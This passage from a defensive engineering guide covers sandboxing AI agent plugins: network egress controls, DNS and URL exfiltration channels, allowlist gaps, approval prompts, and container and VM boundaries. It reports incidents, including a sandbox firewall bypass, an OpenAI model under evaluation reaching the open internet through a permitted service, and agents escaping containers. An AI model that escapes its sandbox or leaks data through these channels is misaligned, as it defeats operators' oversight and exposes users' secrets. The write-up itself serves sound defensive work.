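| A host function for one service | One job, such as fetching exchange rates | Whatever the function's arguments can express, to that service only | None, if the host fixes the address | New code for each service |
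| A proxy with a list of permitted hosts | Use ordinary web libraries with any service on the list | Anything the plugin can read, to any service on the list | Only through the services on the list | Somebody has to review the list as tasks and services change |
| Open access | Use any service | Anything the plugin can read, to anyone | Everything the machine can reach | None until something goes wrong |

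A plugin can often work without network access because the host can fetch the data before the plugin starts. For example, a plugin that draws a chart from a spreadsheet doesn't need a connection if the host has already downloaded the spreadsheet.

When a proxy controls network access, the plugin's environment can connect only to the proxy, which forwards only requests to permitted hosts. A proxy that decrypts traffic can also enforce narrower rules, such as permitting downloads from one folder of a site but no uploads. Cloudflare (2026), which sells network services and sandboxes for agents, offers such a proxy and creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox.

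The sandbox sold by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, has open network access by default, so an agent can install packages and download data without any setup. Operators can limit access to a list of hosts or cut off the network while the sandbox is running. Vercel suggests starting with open access to install packages, closing it before running untrusted code, and reopening it after a user approves sending the results.

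A malicious package can run code during installation, while the network is open, so the operator should add private files only after closing it. Reopening the network is also risky, because code can copy a private file while the network is closed and send it later. It would be safer for the host to collect the results and send them itself.

### The checks in FreeSDN's web client

A mediated client is a host function that sends requests on a plugin's behalf. The network-management platform FreeSDN has a general one, which plugins use through an object with `get`, `post`, `put` and `delete` methods. FreeSDN applies the same checks to plugin requests as to its own outgoing requests. These checks show how much work it takes to block internal addresses properly.

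**Fixed address resolution.** Before a program can connect to `rates.example`, it has to look up the name's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS). A client is vulnerable if it looks up the name, checks that the address is public, and then passes the name to a web library that looks it up again. An attacker who owns the domain can return a public address the first time and an internal one the second time, which is called DNS rebinding. FreeSDN prevents this by looking up the name once, checking the address, and connecting to that same address.

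A name can also have several addresses. acdp, a Rust library, refuses the request if any of them is forbidden, so an attacker can't hide a private address behind a public one. The client must still check the server's certificate against the original name, or it would lose HTTPS's protection against impostors.

**Refusal of private ranges.** FreeSDN always refuses cloud metadata services, addresses that lead back to the machine itself, and several other special ranges. It normally refuses private ranges such as 192.168.x.x too, but the platform's owner can make exceptions for named hosts. FreeSDN needs these exceptions for some of its own traffic because it manages office equipment. The check also catches private addresses written in IPv6 notation, such as `::ffff:192.168.1.1`.

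**No redirects.** A web server can answer a request by redirecting the client to another address, and many clients follow automatically. Foolish Manifesto's *Building Secure UserAgents* points out that checking only the first address is not enough, because a public site can redirect the client to an internal address. FreeSDN follows no redirects, which is simple but makes requests fail if a service has moved. A client could follow redirects safely by repeating every check for each new address.

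**Limits on time and size.** FreeSDN limits a plugin's request to 60 seconds and the response to 10 MB. Without such limits, a server could keep the host waiting or fill its memory. Some clients restart the timeout whenever data arrives, so a server that sends one byte every few seconds can hold the connection open indefinitely. A Foolish Manifesto recommends a single time limit for the whole request.

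FreeSDN also removes certain headers, the lines of extra information in a request, so that a plugin can't use them to manipulate a proxy.

These checks protect internal systems but don't restrict which public servers a plugin may contact. FreeSDN's permissions cover devices and alerts, not network destinations, so a plugin can post whatever it has read to any public address. Owncast, a program for running live video streams, is stricter. According to its *Plugin Manifest reference*, a plugin that uses the web must declare both a `network.fetch` permission and the hosts it will call. As with Plex's Elevated policy, the plugin's author writes the list, so the operator has to review it.

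A mediated client is useful only if plugins have to go through it, and a malicious FreeSDN plugin can bypass it by using a library that the platform has already loaded. The automation platform Activepieces has a similar guard for JavaScript. Its *Network security* describes the guard as reliable against accidental SSRF but not against deliberately malicious code, which can bypass it by starting another program or using native code. Activepieces tells operators who run untrusted code to also block the metadata service and private IP ranges in their network infrastructure.

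FastMCP, a Python framework for connecting tools to agents, normally looks up and pins network addresses itself when it fetches certain login data. An operator can instead set it to send those requests through a trusted proxy, which then looks up the addresses and decides where traffic may go.

### The converter's grant

The currency converter should get a host function for one service. It needs nothing else from the network, and the host's side is short:

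```python
CURRENCIES = {"USD", "EUR", "GBP", "JPY"}

def fetch_rates(source):
    if type(source) is not str or source not in CURRENCIES:
        raise ValueError("unknown currency")
    return client.get("https://rates.example/latest?base=" + source)
```

Here `client` is a mediated client with checks like FreeSDN's. The plugin chooses one of four currency codes, and the host builds the address. The first condition checks the code's exact type, as the host does with the converter's `Decimal` result, because a plugin could define a string subclass that compares equal to "USD" but contains something else.

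This function is the kind of constrained tool that Williams recommends. A proxy that permits only `rates.example` would also keep the converter from reaching internal systems, and the plugin's author could use an ordinary web library. But the plugin would then write the whole request, so it could send much more than a currency code.

### How much fits in one request

Suppose the converter has access to a key of 100 characters and can send requests to `rates.example` through a proxy. It could request this address:

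```
https://rates.example/latest?base=USD&note=<the key>
```

The part before the key has 43 characters, so the whole address, with its 100-character key, has 143. Some characters need a longer code in a web address, but even if each character of the key took three, the total would be only 343. The HTTP standard recommends that programs support addresses of at least 8,000 characters, which is enough for 79 unencoded keys of this length.

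Restricting the plugin to read-only requests doesn't help. A `GET` request asks a server for data, but the server has to receive the address to answer it, and many servers log the addresses they receive.

Rate limits don't protect the key either, because a plugin can send it out in a single request. FastGPT's *Workflow nodes* describes a comparable web client for model-based applications that allows 30 requests per run. If each request had an address of 8,000 characters, a plugin could send almost 240,000 characters in one run, or roughly 40,000 words of English. Rate limits are still useful because they stop a plugin from overloading a service or running up a bill.

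The narrow `fetch_rates` function leaks much more slowly. If the exchange-rate service supported 128 currencies, each choice of currency could convey seven bits, because 2⁷ = 128. A key of 100 characters, each drawn from a set of 64, contains 600 bits. The plugin would need 86 requests to send the key, and someone with access to the service's logs would have to decode them. With a limit of one request per hour, this would take more than three days, so rate limits do slow a leak once the host controls what each request contains.

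The host can close this channel too by downloading the rates for every supported currency once an hour and having `fetch_rates` read from the stored copy. The converter's choices would then have no effect on the outgoing traffic. This works for few plugins, because the host usually can't fetch every possible answer in advance. For the rest, the dependable protection is to make sure the plugin can't read the secret.

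### What a list of hosts misses

Many plugins need several services, and model-written code may need different ones for each task. A proxy that allows only listed hosts is the practical way to give them network access, but they can still misuse that access in several ways.

A program can leak data through a name lookup, before it opens a connection that a host list could refuse. If the local DNS server doesn't know the name, it passes the query on to a server run by the domain's owner, along with any data the program put in the name. A full name can have up to 253 characters, which is enough to hold a 100-character key.

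The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes this problem in an Amazon service that runs agents' code. The security company BeyondTrust found that the service's sandbox mode, which was supposed to have no network access, still allowed DNS queries. Data could leave in the queries and commands could return in the answers, so an attacker could control the sandbox interactively. BeyondTrust rated the issue 7.5. Amazon considered the behaviour intended and told customers who need complete isolation to use a private network instead, with a firewall for DNS queries.

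Vercel's strictest setting blocks all network traffic, including DNS. A sandbox that uses a proxy doesn't need DNS, because the proxy can look up the permitted names. Sending lookups to a trusted DNS server is weaker, because that server will still forward queries about an attacker's domain unless it refuses unknown names.

Another gap is that many permitted services accept uploads from anyone. An operator may add `github.com` to the list so that an agent can download source code. A malicious plugin can then use a key to the attacker's own GitHub account to upload the user's files there, and the list permits it because the hostname is the same. Wildcards make this worse when a hosting company gives its customers their own subdomains, because an entry such as `*.hosting.example` permits every customer's site, including one an attacker has just created. Vercel's policies can limit access to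 an individual storage area in Amazon's S3 service, which is better than permitting the whole service.

The filter can also fail. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* gives two examples: an empty list that permits everything instead of nothing, and a host name that the policy checker and the proxy interpret differently. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel's firewall runs outside the sandbox's virtual machine and checks both connections and DNS queries. In August 2026, the company offered $1 million in bounties for defeating the sandbox, including its firewall.

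Two months later, the security company AIR published a way past the filter, Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. Code in the sandbox sent a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While handling the certificate, that server passed the data on to a second server, which the attacker controlled. The sandbox never communicated with the attacker's server, so only permitted traffic passed through the firewall. AIR's co-founder said that Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but couldn't rule that out.

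AIR's attack worked because the approved server could reach places the sandbox couldn't. This can happen with any permitted service. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation reached the open internet through a service its sandbox permitted, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026).

GitLab advises operators to treat any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it were exposed to the internet. They should limit the service's outgoing connections, block functions the sandbox doesn't need and watch for unusual traffic. For example, a server that supplies software packages should be able to contact only the registries it gets them from. This advice applies only to services the operator runs, because an operator who adds `github.com` to an allowlist can't control what GitHub's servers contact.

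### Deny by default or ask the user

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, lists control of outgoing traffic as one of three mandatory protections for coding agents in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The other two block the agent from writing files outside its workspace and from changing its own configuration. The team says a sandboxed process shouldn't open a connection without a person's approval, except to hosts on a narrow list. It also recommends keeping a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that individual users can't override, and sending DNS lookups only to designated servers.

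NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a later post, recommends denying all traffic by default and allowing only what the agent's tasks require. In six months of assessing agents, NVIDIA's team found that missing traffic controls were among the four most common weaknesses in the agents it could exploit. Where the controls were strict, the testers couldn't connect directly to the agent's machine and had to do everything by persuading the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They often still obtained credentials, because the agent could read them and repeated them in the chat. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so it's unclear how much the controls hinder an attacker.

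A fixed list of allowed sites works better for an agent with a known job than for a general coding agent, because nobody can predict which documentation site or package registry a coding agent's next task will need. If the sandbox blocks too much, users may turn it off altogether, which is the best argument for allowing access with approval.

Zed's *Sandboxing* explains that commands run by the code editor's built-in agent have no network access until the user approves a request for a specific host or for the whole network. The agent must give a reason, which appears in the prompt, and the user can approve the request once, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. Zed advises users to prefer approving a single host over the whole network and to choose one-time approval for unfamiliar commands.

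NVIDIA would not accept the two longer approvals. It argues that a sandbox should never remember an approval, because an attacker can later use access that the user granted for a legitimate purpose. But asking every time produces more prompts, and NVIDIA also warns that people who see many prompts start approving them without reading. A sensible compromise is to allow routine hosts through a short, reviewed list and ask each time about any other host, which fits NVIDIA's advice to keep such lists narrow.

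Under either policy, a prompt shows the user the name of a host but not necessarily the data that the command will send there. The agent's stated reason is little help after a successful prompt injection, because the model that writes it is following the attacker's instructions. A request to contact `github.com` "to check the latest release" looks the same whether or not the command also uploads the user's files.

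A sandbox's technical limits may also force the user to approve more network access than the agent needs. On macOS and Linux, Zed uses a proxy to limit commands to approved hosts, and programs that ignore proxy settings may not work. On Windows, its sandbox can't filter by host, so an agent that needs one website has to request access to the entire network.

A sound approval can become outdated when a plugin changes. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines and keeps their credentials in a proxy outside those machines. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that, from version 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, a change to a third-party agent kit could cause the product to send credentials to new destinations without asking the developer again. The flaw affected 13 service integrations, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026 that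 restricts each credential to its approved destinations. A host should tie a plugin's network access to the reviewed version and ask again if an update adds a destination.

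## What a separate process, container or virtual machine adds

If import checks, guards and mediated web clients run in the agent's process, a plugin that escapes its restrictions there can change or skip all of them. An outer boundary is isolation enforced outside the language, usually by the kernel or the processor. It determines what the plugin can still reach after an escape.

### What each boundary enforces

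The weakest outer boundary is a subprocess that the host starts for the plugin. It has its own memory, so the plugin holds no references to the agent's objects. The stack-frame escape from RestrictedPython would end at the subprocess's first frame and wouldn't reach the agent's variables. The host can also kill a subprocess that loops forever.

But the subprocess normally inherits the agent's account and environment variables, so it can open the same files and connections. On some Linux systems, it can also read the agent's memory through the kernel's debugging interface. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* rates the security of ordinary Python in a subprocess as "non-existent".

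Running the plugin under a separate account protects the user's files because the kernel checks that account's permissions rather than the user's. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) points out that a separate account also limits what an agent can install or repair, and that unrestricted use of `sudo`, which runs commands as administrator, defeats the separation.

Linux can also restrict a process under the same account. Its seccomp feature runs a small filter on every system call, and the filter can permit the call, refuse it or kill the process. Any program the process starts gets the same filter, so a plugin can't escape it by starting a shell. However, the filter can check only the call's number and direct arguments. A file name is text stored elsewhere in memory, which the filter can't read, so it can stop a plugin from opening any files but can't permit one folder and refuse another. The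 Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox".

Landlock, another Linux feature, fills that gap with rules about folders and network ports. Its goal is to restrict ambient rights, such as access to the whole file system, for a set of processes (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). A program can apply these rules to itself without administrator rights.

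A container gives a group of processes a private view of files, other processes and the network, and the kernel can cap their memory and processor time. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes. The software that sets up containers can also have flaws. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, gives the example of CVE-2024-21626 in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. The flaw leaked a file descriptor for a host folder into the container, which a malicious container could use to reach the host's files.

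A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A plugin that takes over this kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. MicroVMs such as Firecracker simulate only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) argues for microVMs on the basis of this architecture but cautions that security also depends on the implementation. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) notes that AI agents have already escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines.

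### Which escapes each boundary contains

| What the plugin does | Subprocess | Subprocess under kernel rules | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows references to the agent's objects | Contained | Contained | Contained | Contained |
| Gets `os`, or exploits an interpreter bug, and opens the user's files | Not contained | Contained if the rules exclude those files | Contained, except for folders the operator shares | Contained, except for folders the operator shares |
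| Exploits a bug in the kernel | Not contained | Not contained, though a filter may block the vulnerable call | Not contained | Contained, unless the monitor has a bug too |
| Misuses a host function | Not contained | Not contained | Not contained | Not contained |
| Returns data that makes the host run code | Not contained | Not contained | Not contained | Not contained |

Agenta's `numpy` escape belongs in the second row. A plain subprocess would still have let the attacker run commands under the server's account, but a container with no shared folders would have limited those commands to an almost empty file system. Similarly, n8n's external mode kept attackers away from its stored credentials.

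An outer boundary can't stop a plugin from misusing a host function because the function runs on the host's side. A plugin in a virtual machine, or even on a separate physical computer, could still use `save_report` to overwrite the agent's settings. *Coding Agents in KVM* makes the related point that physical separation doesn't restrict network actions or protect credentials that the operator supplies.

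The host has to limit the functions themselves. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving each step of a task only the tool it needs. In the paper's example, an agent calculates a total and then emails it. During the calculation, the agent has only the calculator, so an injected instruction can't make it send anything. The email step is still exposed, because a corrupted total or an attacker's text can end up in the message.

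The last row describes the flaw in smolagents' remote executor, which rebuilt objects from `pickle` data. Code in the sandbox could therefore return data that ran a command on the host, without attacking the container or virtual machine. The Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) traced the flaw to a lack of proper validation. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and lists every version up to 1.23.0 as affected. Hugging Face now uses JSON, which carries only data, by default and warns developers to enable `pickle` only if they fully trust the remote environment.

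### Sandlock

Setting up seccomp and Landlock by hand takes some expertise. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source tool that combines them for agents on a developer's own computer. The tool needs no administrator rights and no container images (the packaged file systems that containers start from).

Wang and Zheng assume that an attacker may influence the code in the sandbox or the data it reads. They trust the kernel, the agent and Sandlock's supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox. Their threat model excludes kernel bugs, attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar traces, and attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources.

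Sandlock starts a new process and makes it wait until the restrictions are in place. It uses Landlock for rules that don't depend on what the program does later, such as which folders it may read, and a seccomp filter to block dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. The kernel enforces both without involving the supervisor.

Sandlock can make other decisions only when the program acts. Suppose the currency converter may connect only to `rates.example`. Sandlock looks up the address once at the start and keeps it fixed. When the plugin tries to connect, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor, which copies the requested address into its own memory, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If the supervisor approved the original call instead, another thread in the plugin could change the address between the check and the connection.

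The agent can also tighten the rules while a program runs, for example by allowing network access during installation and removing it before tests begin. Wang and Zheng caution that recognising a program by name, such as the download tool `curl`, isn't a security control, because malicious code can rename the program.

A pipeline of sandboxes can divide the permissions for one task among its stages. For example, the first stage can read a private file but has no network access, while the second has network access but receives only what the first sends it. A compromised first stage can still put harmful text into its output, so the second stage has to treat that output as untrusted.

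Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. Running the small program `echo` took about 5 milliseconds longer in Sandlock than without it, based on the median of 20 runs. The total was about 6 milliseconds, and Docker, a popular container system, took 44 times as long. They also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients:

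| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Median network round trip when the supervisor handles each message | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds | 19 microseconds |

The round-trip times come from a separate test with small messages. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

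The security evidence is more limited. Sandlock enforced the policy in all ten checks, but these covered simple cases, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to an unlisted host, not attempts to break Sandlock. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, whose public code repository contains the tool. Independent comparisons would help, but there are few. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on how agents run code and found that researchers almost never tested isolation systems and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark.

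Kernel support also varies. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* recommends that programs drop rules an older kernel doesn't support, so they still run, but with weaker protection. Sandlock instead won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers on one machine.

### Monty's worker processes

Monty's worker processes also protect the agent from crashes. Pydantic's *Pools* explains that no interpreter of this kind can be made fully safe from crashes, for example when a program nests too many calls and exhausts the memory set aside for them. If a worker crashes, the plugin's session ends, but the agent keeps running and the pool replaces the worker.

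The worker is not a strong barrier to an attacker. According to Pydantic, Monty runs without a container, seccomp filter or virtual machine. An attacker who escaped the interpreter would still have the application's privileges on that machine and could open the user's files. Pydantic's commercial version puts the workers in an otherwise empty container, usually on a different machine from the agent.

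Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)* adds that workers must never start other programs. The pool stops an overrunning plugin by killing one process, and any program that process had started would keep running. Ordinary plugins can't break this rule, but an attacker who has escaped the interpreter could. Willison (2026) reported in May that Monty's time and memory limits appeared to work as advertised.

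Pydantic also compared the speed of several sandboxes. "New sandbox" is the time from requesting a sandbox to receiving the result of `1 + 1`, and the next column is the time for ten commands in a sandbox that already exists:

| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, pool already open | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Monty, new pool | 5 ms | 0.4 ms | 5 ms |
| Monty's commercial server, connection already open | 2 ms | 5 ms | 7 ms |
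| CPython compiled to WebAssembly, in Wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms | 200 ms |
| Docker on the same machine | 195 ms | 700 ms | 900 ms |
| Daytona, a remote sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 1,900 ms |
| Pyodide in Deno, a JavaScript runtime | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | 2,700 ms |

Pydantic ran most of these tests on 3 September 2026 on an Apple M3 Max with 96 GB of memory in London, and usually measured each new sandbox once. Monty's 0.8 milliseconds is the median of 20 runs three weeks later. The figures for the commercial server, which date from November, exclude the network delay of a real deployment because the containers ran on one machine.

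Pydantic, Monty's vendor, chose a test that favors it. Monty's main row uses a worker that is already running, while Docker starts from nothing, although a host could also start containers in advance. In the second column, Monty keeps its state between commands, while the other sandboxes, as Pydantic set them up, had to rerun all earlier commands before each new one. They wouldn't need to if the model wrote a single program for the whole task. Daytona advertises sandbox creation in under 90 milliseconds, which Pydantic couldn't reproduce with the default settings.

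Pydantic didn't measure a local virtual machine. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, and Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a currency converter that runs once in a conversation. But at Docker's speed, an agent that starts a new sandbox for each of 30 short commands a minute would spend about six seconds of every minute waiting.

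### What else a boundary costs

When the converter runs in a separate process, the host can no longer pass it a Python object directly. The host has to turn each value into a message, and the converter's process builds a copy from it. A call to `fetch_rates` becomes a message containing "USD", which the host checks before it fetches the rates and sends them back. Exchanging messages adds some delay to every call, so a plugin that needs a thousand rates should request them all at once.

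If a Monty plugin returns a function or an instance of a class it defines, the host receives only a text description, such as `<C object at 0x5>`, and can't distinguish it from an identical ordinary string. Pydantic also limits each message to 256 MiB, so a plugin can't return a larger table in one message.

Containers and virtual machines also need maintenance. Somebody has to build and update the images, decide which folders to share, clean up old sandboxes and investigate failures that occur only there. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network, a start-up community and university forums, and treats the result as an informal signal. Respondents complained about difficult installation and having to set up their tools again inside the sandbox, among other things.

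### Why keep import limits inside the boundary?

An import allowlist still has three uses inside a container or virtual machine. First, it exposes errors earlier. If the converter's author imports `shutil`, a module for copying and deleting files, the plugin fails at once with a message naming the module. Without the allowlist, the plugin might run for weeks before it tries to access a forbidden folder, or it might save a file in a container that the host later deletes.

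A reviewer can also use the list to see what the plugin needs. An update that adds `subprocess` to a list of `json` and `decimal` is worth questioning, although the list doesn't show everything those modules can reach. Finally, import limits prevent accidents where the boundary allows access. If the operator shares a folder of invoices with the container, a badly written plugin can delete every invoice without escaping. NVIDIA similarly argues that blocking individual commands may help if the operating system's restrictions are badly configured, though good restrictions should make it unnecessary.

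The objection is that these limits give operators false confidence, as Armin Rigo said of Python's old `rexec` module. For example, the code interpreter in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, was meant to run Python in Docker. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), it switched to an import-restricted sandbox inside Python whenever it couldn't reach Docker, so an operator who had chosen Docker could lose its protection without noticing. The sandbox's blocklist left out `ctypes`, which let a plugin call C functions and escape.

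CrewAI replied that its documentation described the fallback, but acknowledged that users might expect Docker to be enforced throughout. It first planned to add `ctypes` to the blocklist and considered an option to stop when Docker was missing. By May 2026, it had removed the whole tool and was directing users to external sandboxes.

This is a good argument against using import limits in place of a boundary, but a weaker one against using both, because CrewAI's users would have been safe from this escape if the tool had refused to run without Docker. A host should therefore refuse to run plugins when its outer boundary is unavailable. Its developers should choose that boundary as if the import check didn't exist, and should describe the check as a way to catch mistakes, not as protection from attackers. The host can leave out the import allowlist if a virtual machine already provides the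 protection and the plugin needs many libraries, because the allowlist may then cause more trouble than it prevents.

### A minimum arrangement for each threat

| Threat | Minimum arrangement |
|---|---|
| Careless author | Import allowlist and reduced built-ins, with a subprocess if a crash or endless loop would do serious harm |
| Malicious author | Virtual machine without keys or personal files, with no egress except through narrow host functions |
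| Steered model | New container, or subprocess under kernel rules, for each task; no keys; only the host functions that the task needs; the user's approval for actions such as payments |

The arrangement for a steered model is the most debatable. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for coding agents but doesn't list it as mandatory. On one person's computer, a container or a tool like Sandlock already blocks the simplest attacks. But a model that can find kernel bugs could exploit one after a prompt injection, so a host that runs a highly capable model, serves several users or holds valuable data should use a virtual machine here too.

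If a colleague wrote the currency converter and somebody has read the code, the approach in the first row is enough. The host can load the converter with `checked_import` and give it only the narrow `fetch_rates` function. Running it in a subprocess with a time limit would also protect the agent from an endless loop.

If the converter's author is unknown, the converter should run in a microVM with no shared folders and no network device. Firecracker can give it a single message channel to the host. The host accepts a request for one of the four currencies and returns the exchange-rate service's reply. The converter sends its answer as text, such as "18.42", and the host turns it into a `Decimal` before checking the range. The host should also occasionally calculate the conversion itself to catch a converter that returns false results.
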